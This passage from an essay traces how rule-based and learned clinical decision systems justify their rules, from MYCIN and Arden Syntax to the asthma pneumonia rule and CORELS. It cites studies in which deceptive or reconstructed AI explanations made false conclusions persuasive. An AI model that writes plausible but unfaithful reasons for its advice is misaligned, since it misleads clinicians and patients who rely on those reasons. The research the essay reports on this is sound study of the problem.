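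Most of MYCIN's causal rules are in the less favourable group. Even a model that broke the steroids rule into smaller steps would need an uncertain link from weakened defences to *E. coli* meningitis. A qualitative model like KARDIO's also wouldn't produce the rule's factor of 0.4, because it determines which disorders are possible, not how often they occur. A builder needs patient records or an expert's estimate for that.

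Physicians' use of causal reasoning suggests a more modest role for these models. Clancey found that physicians use it mainly to check a diagnosis or make sense of something odd. Keravnou and Washbrook describe a similar division in NEOMYCIN, which normally searches its taxonomy of diseases and falls back on a network of causes when the taxonomy is not enough. NEOMYCIN can also use the network to explain how a disease accounts for the patient's findings, even when it did not need the network to find the diagnosis.

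## Reasons written after the rule, and their effect on users

The builders of XPLAIN and KARDIO had to formalise a body of knowledge before they could derive rules from it. For a builder who already has working rules, it is much less work to write a sentence of explanation for each one and store it with the rule. This is an after-the-fact reason, written once the rule exists instead of taken from the reasoning that produced it. It may well be correct, but the system reaches the same conclusions whatever the sentence contains, so errors in it do not show up in the advice.

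### Canned text

Programmers call such stored sentences canned text. Tong found that most commercial shells had no other way of explaining the content of their rules. JEMAH, Tong's own machine translation system, kept the texts in files separate from its grammar rules. Each record held the rule's name, its author, the date of the last change, some keywords, and a short and a long description. One description reads "positions ARG1 to the right of the governor of an active clause". A linguist can learn from this what the rule does, but not why the grammar needs it.

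In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes made a more ambitious proposal, that builders write "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" rules. In their design, each rule includes an English restatement, the name of the person who supplied it, the date of the last update, and pointers to the cases it came from. The builder also records why each screening clause is placed where it is, which a reader of MYCIN's alcoholic rule needs to know about the age clause. Fennel and Johannes advised builders to give great weight to their earliest interviews with experts when looking for explanations. A reason noted in an interview at least comes from the expert who stated the rule, whereas a maintainer who adds one years later may be guessing.

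The main weakness of canned text is that someone can change the rule without changing the text. Suppose the old Digitalis Therapy Advisor had stored this sentence: "If calcium is above 10, I reduce the dose by a quarter, because calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity." Suppose a maintainer then raised the threshold to 11 but did not update the sentence. A physician whose patient had a calcium level of 10.5 would read that the program had reduced the dose when it had not. Tests of the program's doses would not reveal the mistake.

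Swartout made this objection and two others in his paper on XPLAIN. The other two are that the builder has to foresee every question users will ask, and that the program cannot rephrase an answer or follow it up because it has no model of what the text means.

A builder can reduce the first problem by having the program translate the threshold and the dose from the rule, as MYCIN translated its clauses, and storing only the part about automaticity. Changing 10 to 11 then leaves the stored part true. This does not help when the reason was wrong, as it was for myxedema. Recording edit dates helps a little more, because the system can prompt a maintainer to check any text last edited before its rule changed.

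### Fields for reasons in clinical standards

Hospitals now have standard places to put such texts. Arden Syntax is a language for writing medical rules that different institutions can share, maintained by the health data standards organisation Health Level Seven (HL7). Each rule is a Medical Logic Module, which contains enough knowledge for a single decision. The module holds the logic that the computer runs, along with a library section of text for people. The table shows the library section's main fields, with entries that an author might write for the tetracycline rule.

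| Field | What it holds | Possible entry | Status in version 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The clinical aim | Prevent permanent staining of children's teeth | Required |
| Explanation | How the module works | Warns a physician who orders tetracycline for a patient under 8 | Required |
| Citations | Published sources | Studies of staining in children who took the drug | Optional |
| Links | Other material | The hospital's antibiotic handbook | Optional |

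HL7's *Arden Syntax 2.10 draft* (2014) gives the status of each field, and Medexter's *Arden Syntax overview*, teaching material from a software company, describes the purpose and explanation fields. The overview also lists fields for the module's author, the medical specialist who supervises its content, and its status (production, research, testing or expired). The standard also lets an author mark a citation as supporting or refuting the module's logic.

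These fields improve on MYCIN. A physician who reads under "purpose" that the rule protects teeth can see why a fatal infection would be an exception. But an author could fill both required fields without mentioning calcium, which would leave a maintainer no help in deciding whether the rule should cover doxycycline. An author could also enter "Prevent the use of tetracycline in young children" as the purpose, which only repeats the rule. The format can ensure that an author writes something, but only a reader with medical knowledge can judge whether it justifies the logic.

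HL7 published edition 3.0 of Arden Syntax in 2023. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems, Edition 3.0* (2023) lists the edition as a trial standard and describes its main change as support for FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records between computer systems.

FHIR has its own format for decision rules, called PlanDefinition. In release 5, which HL7 published in 2023, a PlanDefinition has a purpose field and can list related documents, each labelled by its relation to the rule, such as "citation", "documentation", "derived-from" or "justification". HL7 intends the "justification" label for documents that people who receive the advice can consult to see why the rule is sound, with a summary of the evidence and relevant guidelines. A program can therefore find the justification and display it beside an alert, though it cannot check that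 the document supports the rule.

Linking a rule to its reason creates a new way for the two to stop matching, since the linked document can change while the rule stays the same. If a hospital had linked a rule against all tetracyclines to the current paediatric advice, the two would have contradicted each other from 2018, when the advice began to allow short courses of doxycycline. Seeing that contradiction would have been useful to anyone who followed the link. A link to a fixed edition would have hidden it, but would have shown accurately what the rule's author relied on.

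### A second program that composes the account

Canned text has the same wording for every patient. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, proposed a more flexible method. They objected that existing explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than its users. In reconstructive explanation, a second program receives the facts of the case and the expert system's conclusion, then looks for a plausible route from the facts to the conclusion. It may use knowledge the expert system lacks. Wick and Thompson called their program REX.

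If MYCIN's Rule 543 had suggested *E. coli* for a patient on steroids, such a program could have used its own facts about the immune system to explain that steroids compromise the patient's defenses against infection. The physician would then have had an explanation that MYCIN's WHY command could not give, although MYCIN itself would not have reasoned this way.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning an expert system follows from the line of explanation a second program presents. If the system's method is too complicated for a user, the second program can substitute a simpler one. Wick compares this to human experts, who often cannot remember how they solved a problem and so put together an account from partial memories and textbook knowledge.

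The German program RIETO is a detailed example of reconstruction. Kühn and Birk (1993, *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*) built it to explain plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. As they collected knowledge from textbooks, old cases and experts, they linked each rule to its source and, where they had one, to a reason. For example, the cutting speed for rough cast iron is limited because the tool would otherwise wear quickly.

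When a user asks why the plan has a particular feature, RIETO collects the knowledge that bears on the feature and applies to the job, keeps what agrees with the plan, and displays the most specific items. It does not use the record of how the planning program chose the feature. In a sample session, a user asks why the cutting tool has an insert of size 15, and RIETO displays a recommendation to use a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section. The user then asks why the recommendation is valid, and finally where it came from. The source is a basic textbook on lathes.

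The user can also propose an alternative and ask why the plan does not use it. RIETO then gathers the arguments for each option. If it finds arguments on both sides, it shows them all, and if they all favour the user's suggestion, it reports that the suggestion is better. A trace could not do this, because it contains only what the planning program considered.

However, RIETO depends on the links, so it cannot justify a rule if the builders recorded no reason for it. It is good at delivering reasons that someone has already written down, but for that part of its work it has the same limits as canned text.

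In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues objected to REX on practical grounds. To explain a conclusion, REX has to find a chain of causes, which is much the same work the expert system has already done. They also noted that builders had been slow to adopt the alternative, Explainable Expert Systems, because it required abstract knowledge that seemed unnecessary for getting the right answers.

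Their own system, which advised software engineers on security, kept a separate description of the subject for use in explanations, and the expert system filled in this description as it reasoned. In the expert system, the relation "prevents" connected five things, including a defence, the damage it prevents, and any damage that would cancel the defence. In the description for readers, it connected only the defence and the damage it prevents. This makes the explanation easier to read, and its facts come from the actual run, but readers will not learn from it what could cancel the defence.

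### Clear accounts and faithful ones

A trace shows what the program did but is often hard to follow. A reconstruction can be clear and medically correct but describe reasoning that the program never did. This could have misled users in the case of the myxedema error in the old Digitalis Therapy Advisor. A reconstructive program with up-to-date medical knowledge could have justified the lower dose by saying that the body removes the drug more slowly in myxedema, which is true but is not why the advisor lowered the dose. The physician would then reasonably believe that the dose was meant to produce the usual level of the drug in the body, when it was meant to produce a lower one.

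Kühn and Birk asked whether a reconstruction deceives the user. They accepted that system developers need a trace to check what the program does, but argued that what matters for other users is the quality of the solution. They imagined three solutions to a problem: the one that works best in practice, the one the system proposes, and the one with the most convincing arguments behind it. A user is badly served if the system's solution or the most convincing one is far from the one that works best, but the distance between those two matters less.

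This is a fair argument if the explanation program can criticise the system, as RIETO can. It is much weaker if the program receives the conclusion and has to find support for it, because it will look for plausible support for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. Kühn and Birk also assumed that the best-supported solution would usually be better than the system's, because the planning program has to ignore some relevant knowledge to find any solution, but they reported no test of this. RIETO examines one feature at a time, so it could favour a cutting tool that suits one operation but causes trouble elsewhere in the plan.

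A system may not need a fixed choice between showing the trace and showing a reconstructed reason. REX let its operator set how closely an explanation had to follow the record of the run, so a maintainer and a physician could get different accounts. Fennel and Johannes accepted leaving out much of the reasoning if the explanation gave the user a feeling for the structure of the problem and how the system searched. A more cautious design would print the trace and the reconstructed reason separately and label each. The physician could then see that Rule 543 produced the advice and that the sentences about the immune system are background from another source.

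Wick suggested another use for reconstruction that does not involve the user. If a system has learned a rule from experience, a second program can try to justify it and may find exceptions that the learning program missed. A failed attempt would be informative, as Swartout's was for myxedema, but a successful one would be weaker evidence because people have found persuasive reasons for many false rules.

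### Reasons written by language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of text. It can write a fluent reason for any of MYCIN's rules in seconds, without the domain model that XPLAIN needed. This removes most of the work of writing reasons after the fact, but it also makes it easy to give a bad rule a plausible-sounding reason.

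In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) asked language models to explain how a patient's complaints were connected to a diagnosis that a doctor or another model had already made. Three experienced doctors judged the results. They agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often when they saw the explanations, but they also found potential errors in the models' output, at rates from 5% to 30%. The study relied on only these three doctors to judge whether the reasons were true, but it suggests that explanations can raise agreement even when a sizeable share of them are faulty.

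Work on rule-based alerts has concentrated on a related task, suggesting improvements to the alerts. Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the logic of seven alerts from a hospital's decision support system and asked it for improvements. Clinicians rated its 36 suggestions alongside 29 that people had written. The clinicians found ChatGPT's suggestions relevant and easy to understand, but only moderately useful, and were reluctant to adopt them without changes. Nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT. The study did not test whether the changed alerts worked better in practice.

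Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of false reasons more directly, though with news headlines instead of medical advice. Participants judged whether headlines were true, then saw a verdict from an AI system, with or without a written explanation. Deceptive explanations led people to believe false headlines, and doubt true ones, more than a wrong verdict alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. People were less easily persuaded when an explanation's logic did not support its verdict, but this does not protect them from a valid argument with a false premise, which they cannot spot without the relevant knowledge.

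The discredited story that bacteria eat the glucose has exactly this form, and a model trained on old textbooks could easily repeat it.

Rules have one advantage over systems that generate a new explanation for each patient. An expert could check one reason for each of MYCIN's rules, correct them, and store the approved versions. These would again be canned text, and someone could later change a rule without updating its reason. But the system could then prompt the language model for a new draft, and the expert would only need to review the reasons for the rules that had changed.

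### A rationale that people can dispute

All these methods rest on the assumption that each rule has a correct reason and that the problem is to obtain it. Clancey gave up this assumption in 1993, arguing that people can give any number of rationalisations for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they interpret it. He now preferred to write a design rationale, which may mean reconsidering the program's goals, and giving a "deeper" explanation of an isolated rule does not do this.

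The four-step chain behind the tetracycline rule works better as a rationale than as proof that the rule is correct. It fails as proof once a physician asks about doxycycline or a fatal infection, but it records that physicians had seen stained teeth, judged the harm serious enough to avoid, and set the cutoff at an age when most teeth have formed. Someone who disagrees can say which of these judgements no longer holds.

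Clancey traced the earlier view to the idea that knowledge passes from experts, through programmers, to users. Programmers, like priests, write down what they receive and add nothing. This idea left no room for users who already knew things, or for a knowledge base that experts and users might maintain together. He wrote that if he had seen this in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to defeat it with cases from the clinic and explain each time why it failed. The exercise would teach them some medicine and show them where the rules stop being reliable.

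His revision does not make every reason equally good. Dentists could test whether doxycycline stains young children's teeth, but people can dispute whether such facts justify the rule for a given purpose. A reader therefore needs the date, author and evidence in an Arden module to know what the author was responding to.

### Whether justifications help users

The best-known comparison of explanation types is Ye and Johnson's *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). They had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system in a laboratory. The system offered trace explanations, justifications, and explanations of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their belief in the conclusions most.

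Ye and Johnson's small study supports the view that a trace leaves out something professionals want. However, greater belief in the advice is an improvement only if the advice is right. Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive reason for a wrong conclusion would also do the most harm in those fields.

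Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, reviewed the experiments of the period and concluded that people want explanations when something looks odd, when they are trying to learn, or when they need particular knowledge to continue a task. Well-designed explanations improved performance, learning and opinions of the system. But people did not use explanations that took much effort to get, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended displaying them automatically where this was not intrusive, or behind a link. They also recommended explanations about the case at hand over general ones, which counts against canned text. They expected explanations with adequate justification, in Toulmin's sense, to be more persuasive and to increase trust and acceptance.

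Later researchers paid more attention to wrong advice. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) watched healthcare professionals use a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. Fuller explanations of the facts behind a diagnosis increased trust in the system, but also made participants rely on it too much. When explanations gave less detail, participants doubted the system and relied too much on their own judgement. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence that both problems occur than of how large they are.

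Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment, in which 457 clinicians in the United States used written cases to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without help. They then saw predictions from either a sound AI model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some of them also saw explanations, which were X-ray images with the areas that had influenced the model highlighted.

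| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 |
| Sound predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | -11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | -9.1 |

The explanations often highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. Yet the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, and this difference was not statistically significant. Because the explanations were pictures, the experiment cannot show how a written justification would have affected the result. It does show that clinicians may miss an error even when the explanation contains evidence of it.

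Training does not remove the danger either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six cases with diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a course on using AI. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice for three of the cases. That group averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. The physicians saw conclusions and supporting text together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answers.

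None of these experiments tested the kind of reason that would help a physician reject a rule's advice. A canned sentence saying that tetracycline stains teeth appears with every warning, whether or not the warning suits the patient. It helps only if the physician notices that this patient is an exception. The rule's author could make that easier by including the exception in the text, for example that a life-threatening infection may outweigh the risk. A fair test would give clinicians both good and bad applications of a rule and count how often they accepted each, with and without the reason.

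### What the FDA asks a system to show

US regulators have had to decide how much a clinical system should reveal about the basis of its advice. A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight of devices. The software must meet four criteria to qualify. The last is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on January 6 and reissued on January 29, gives the agency's current interpretation.

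To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the product's purpose, with its intended users and patients
- the medical information it needs as input, how to obtain it, why it is relevant, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data they relied on, and the results of clinical studies
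- relevant information about the particular patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data

The guidance adds that users should be able to identify the sources, such as a clinical guideline with its date or version, and that they benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. It also recommends putting the information that matters most to the decision first and not overloading the reader. The recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

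MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands would have covered the part about applying the logic to the patient, but not the sources or the validation. A rule with a dated citation, as in Arden Syntax, would come closer. But the guidance does not ask for a causal account of each rule. For the tetracycline rule, a dated guideline reference and a summary of the evidence would probably be enough, even without any mention of calcium. This is a reasonable standard for the many medical rules whose mechanism nobody fully understands. It lets a physician check whether the advice has support, but gives less help in working out an exception that the guideline does not cover.

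The agency is also wary of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which its guidance notes is stronger when people have to act quickly. It therefore does not accept software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under the fourth criterion, however good the explanation, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides by agency staff Faruq and Deoras (2026), gives an example. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements can escape device regulation in practice, while the same program predicting an event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion.

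Another example in the guidance is close to MYCIN's work. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But bacterial meningitis can kill within hours, so a modern MYCIN that advised on a suspected case could fall under device regulation even if it had a sound justification for every rule.

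## Rules learned from data

A learning program can write if-then rules without interviewing an expert. It searches records of past cases for conditions that tend to accompany a certain outcome, and keeps the ones that predict it best. There may be nobody to ask why such a rule holds, whereas Clancey could go back to MYCIN's physicians and ask about theirs, even if some of them struggled to answer.

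### How a program picks a rule

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom physicians could safely treat at home, which costs much less than a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 findings to use, such as age, asthma and blood pressure. Each record also showed whether the patient had died in hospital, and about 11% had. The researchers trained the methods on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

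One of the eight methods learned rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe its two stages:

1. A program called RL generates a large set of plausible rules. It starts with general conditions, makes them more specific, and keeps a rule if its strength exceeds a threshold and it covers at least one new patient. One example predicts high risk if the systolic blood pressure is below 60.
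2. A second program, OP, puts the strongest rule first. It then recalculates the strength of the others, giving more weight to patients whom the chosen rules misclassify, and adds the next best. Finally it decides how many rules to keep, by finding the number that makes the least costly errors on the training records.

RL measures a rule's strength with a certainty factor, as MYCIN did. Bruce Buchanan, who had written about MYCIN's metarules with Davis, was one of the researchers. Physicians supplied MYCIN's factors, but RL calculates its factors from how often each rule was right and wrong in the records and how common each outcome was.

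The design also separates two judgements that MYCIN's factors combined. RL's number measures only how well a rule predicts, and OP accounts for the seriousness of mistakes by weighting each type of error. When OP weighted both types equally, its rules labelled 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 422 of those patients died. When it gave a death in the low-risk group 30 times the weight of a false alarm, the rules labelled 1,521 patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, which is about the 1% rate the clinicians had asked for.

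Neither stage uses any explanation of why a rule holds. The rule about blood pressure has an obvious medical basis, since very low pressure deprives the organs of blood, but RL would have kept the rule even if the same counts had arisen by coincidence. Every learned rule therefore starts in Clancey's lowest grade, empirical association, even when physicians understand the cause.

### The asthma rule

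*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the learned rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Neither of the two 1990s papers includes this rule, but Rich Caruana co-authored the 1997 comparison, and the 2015 paper found the same pattern again in the same records.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A program that used the rule to decide who could stay at home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

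Testing the rules on the other 4,352 records could not have revealed this. The same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way, so asthma would have predicted survival in those records too. Mozetič's comparison of KARDIO's learned rules with the heart model that produced them had a similar limitation.

Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that fails here, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They had to assume this because all their patients were in hospital. They acknowledged that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have given better data, but it would have been unethical because some severely ill people would have ended up at home.

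A later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), came closer to the data needed. It used 2,287 patients, some of whom physicians had treated at home, and predicted a broader set of bad outcomes, including severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. A patient whom intensive care saves from respiratory failure therefore no longer counts as a good outcome. The data still reflect physicians' choices about where to treat patients. If physicians treated only the mildest asthma cases at home, those patients would look safer than asthma patients in general.

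### What the researchers could see

The researchers noticed the asthma rule because they could read it and it contradicted what physicians know about asthma, and this affected their choice of model. The most accurate models were neural networks, which make predictions by combining many numerical weights that people cannot easily interpret. On one set of pneumonia data, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding its own weight. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived, so random guessing gives 0.5.

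Caruana and colleagues report that the team nevertheless considered the networks too risky to use on patients. If the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The team knew several ways to correct this mistake, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home.

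The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but only as a single weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive. Setting it to zero removes the error but does not record that asthma is dangerous. To make it positive, someone has to decide how dangerous asthma is, and that number has to come from outside the records.

A reader can still miss problems in a readable set of rules. Each of OP's rule sets had between 90 and 427 rules, which voted on each patient according to their strengths. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that the system never learned rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the data contained misleading patterns about both.

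Caruana's team discovered this in a newer type of model, which adds up a separate curve for each finding and for some pairs of findings. It predicted slightly better than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and its curves made the following patterns visible:

| Pattern in the model | Probable or possible source |
|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk | Intensive care and earlier treatment |
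| Chronic lung disease and past chest pain lower the risk | Perhaps also earlier or more aggressive care |
| The risk is lower if nobody measured blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble | Physicians seem not to order the test for patients who look healthy |
| The risk is the same for all heart rates from 40 to 120 | The database contains no rates in this range, apparently because staff recorded normal rates as 0 |
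| The risk jumps at about age 67 | Perhaps retirement, with changes in activity and health insurance |

The third and fourth patterns come from how hospitals test patients and keep records, not from pneumonia. A rule based on either might predict well for years and then fail when a hospital changed its forms. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal and leave it to medical experts to explain them.

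### Rules that hold only in their place

In the pneumonia study, the rules' votes could be counted in any order. Many learning programs instead produce a decision list, or rule list, in the form "if, else if, else". The first rule that matches a case determines the prediction, so each later rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched.

Suppose a program learns this list from patients whom doctors have referred with suspected meningitis:

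1. If the patient has a stiff neck, predict meningitis.
2. Else if the patient has a headache, predict migraine.
3. Else predict neither.

These invented counts cover the patients who had a headache:

| Patients with a headache | Meningitis | Migraine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stiff neck (caught by rule 1) | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Without a stiff neck (reach rule 2) | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| All | 67 | 33 | 100 |

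Rule 2 is right for 27 of the 30 patients who reach it, or 90%. On its own, "if the patient has a headache, predict migraine" would be right for only 33 of the 100. Because the rule as written is usually wrong, a justification has to explain why a headache without a stiff neck suggests migraine.

This is the same kind of dependency as in the Prolog program for finding the larger of two numbers, and the missing condition grows with every rule. To understand the tenth rule, a reader has to add the negation of the previous nine. The people who chose MYCIN's clause order could at least explain why they chose it. A learning program chooses an order because it reduces the number of errors, so the reader can reconstruct the dependency but has to look elsewhere for a reason.

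### A list that predicts new charges

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest score and proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules scores lower. A list's score is the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule.

They applied it to 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, had assessed before trial. The aim was to predict whether each person would face a new criminal charge within two years. The penalty was 0.005, so a further rule was worth adding only if it removed errors for more than 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people. In most of the runs, CORELS found this list or a very similar one:

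1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Else if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior crimes, predict yes.
3. Else if the person has more than three prior crimes, predict yes.
4. Else predict no.

Its average accuracy on new cases was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions.

Reordering the first three rules does not affect any prediction, because they all predict yes, but it can change the explanation. A 19-year-old man with five prior crimes matches rules 1 and 3. In the published order, a trace explanation would show his age and sex. If rule 3 came first, the trace would show his criminal record instead. Both traces would be accurate, but a judge might react to them very differently.

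In some of the other lists, the order changes the predictions too. One of them predicts whether New York police officers will find a weapon on someone they have stopped and then frisked or searched. If the reason for the stop was a suspicious object, it predicts yes. Otherwise it predicts yes for stops on transit authority property, no for stops on housing authority property, yes for other stops in Manhattan, and no everywhere else. For a stop on housing authority property in Manhattan, without a suspicious object, the list predicts no. If the housing and Manhattan rules changed places, it would predict yes.

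Officers found weapons in only about 3.3% of these stops, so Angelino and colleagues resampled the training data to balance stops with and without a weapon. As a result, "yes" means roughly that a weapon is more likely than average. A group in which 5% of stops turned up a weapon could receive a "yes", even though officers found no weapon in the other 95%. The list does not include this information, so someone who read only the rules could badly misjudge what they predict.

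Angelino and colleagues wrote that CORELS's models are predictive only and that nobody should use them to make policy, partly because they are not causal. The Florida list predicts new charges. A young man with three prior crimes may be more likely to commit another crime, or police may watch him more closely and so be more likely to charge him. Either cause would produce the same rule, just as the hospitals' treatment produced the asthma rule.

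### Rules that can stand alone

A decision set is an unordered collection of rules with no "else" between them, and each rule has to predict well by itself. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) describes a program that learns such sets. It looks for accurate sets with few, short rules that rarely apply to the same case.

Researchers recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford to test whether people understand decision sets better than decision lists. Each student received either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records. The students described in words which patients the model would diagnose with a certain disease, then did the same for another disease. They also answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether the given facts were enough to be sure that a patient had lung cancer.

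| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students who had the list often described a rule without the conditions it inherited from the rules above it. The migraine rule is easy to misread in this way. These students knew how if-then-else statements work, so people without that training might do worse.

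The two models came from different learning programs, so the study did not isolate the effect of the "else". The list also left two of the rarer diseases without any rule. But the gap in the descriptions was so large that order probably had a good deal to do with it.

The rules are not fully independent. If a patient matches two rules that predict different diseases, the program uses the rule that performed better on the training data, and if no rule matches, it predicts the most common disease. In the three datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, 14% to 22% of cases matched either conflicting rules or no rule.

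The students' scores also measure only how well they understood the model. One of the decision set's rules predicts lung cancer for anyone aged 50 or over who smokes and has a respiratory illness. A student who applied this rule correctly got the question right, even though most such patients do not have lung cancer. The decision set's AUC on the medical data was only 0.61, and nobody asked the students why any rule held or whether they believed it. A decision set makes it much easier to see what each rule means, which a reader has to know before asking for a reason.

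### Whether a readable rule is enough

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), legal scholar Andrew Selbst and information scientist Solon Barocas argue that a learned model can be inscrutable, meaning that people cannot follow it even when they can inspect it, or nonintuitive, meaning that people can follow it but cannot see why its patterns should hold. An inscrutable model calls for a sensible description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one calls for an explanation of "why the rules are what they are".

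This is close to the difference between a trace explanation and a justification. Selbst and Barocas add that people get from one to the other by reading a description of the rules and judging it by intuition, usually without noticing. Intuition works when a rule is obviously sensible or obviously wrong, but fails when a rule is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas think machine learning is most valuable in these strange cases, because it can find true patterns that nobody would have imagined.

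In the pneumonia study, the misleading rule about asthma was easy to spot because physicians already knew that asthma was dangerous. The jump in risk at age 67 was harder to explain, and Caruana and colleagues could only suggest causes. The most dangerous rule may be one that agrees with intuition but holds in the records for some other reason, because no reader would have a motive to question it.

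Selbst and Barocas recommend documenting how the developers built a model, including the options they rejected, which serves the same purpose as Clancey's design rationale. For the pneumonia rules, the most useful facts would be that every patient was in hospital and that the database recorded missing and normal values in the same way. The 1997 paper includes both, along with the assumption about treatment at home. A reader of that paper could have predicted that some rules would reflect hospital care, but not which ones.

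Cynthia Rudin, a leading advocate of interpretable models, co-wrote the CORELS paper, which describes rule lists as interpretable "because the rules provide a reason for each prediction". The reason here is the rule that matched, which is also what MYCIN's WHY command provided. A stronger argument for rule lists is that people can dispute a model they can see. Angelino and colleagues claim that the fairness of their list is much easier to debate than that of COMPAS, not that the list is fair.

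A visible rule allows a defendant to make two kinds of challenge. He can object that the facts are wrong, for example that he has three prior crimes and not four. This requires only the rule and his record, and it matters in practice because Angelino and colleagues note that officials in serious criminal trials had miscalculated even a public score with nine factors. He can also object that the rule itself is unsound, but for that he needs evidence from outside the model, as the pneumonia researchers needed their knowledge of asthma. A hidden model makes both challenges much harder.

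Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, accept that interpretable models may be less accurate in medicine and elsewhere, but prefer that trade-off to relying on explanations that a second program adds to a model nobody can read. The results here suggest that the loss of accuracy varies. CORELS matched COMPAS in accuracy, and Caruana's readable model was as accurate as the best alternatives he tested on pneumonia. On Lakkaraju's medical data, the decision set had an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the best unreadable model.

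### Learning what treatment changes

A program could learn a better rule about asthma if it compared patients who had received the same care. These invented counts show how the comparison can reverse the rule:

| Deaths among pneumonia patients | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) |
| Without asthma | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) | 1,110 of 10,000 (11.1%) |

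Within each kind of care, patients with asthma die more often than patients without it. The totals in the last column show the reverse because 90% of the asthma patients, but only 10% of the others, received the treatment that works best. A learner given only that column infers that asthma lowers the risk of death.

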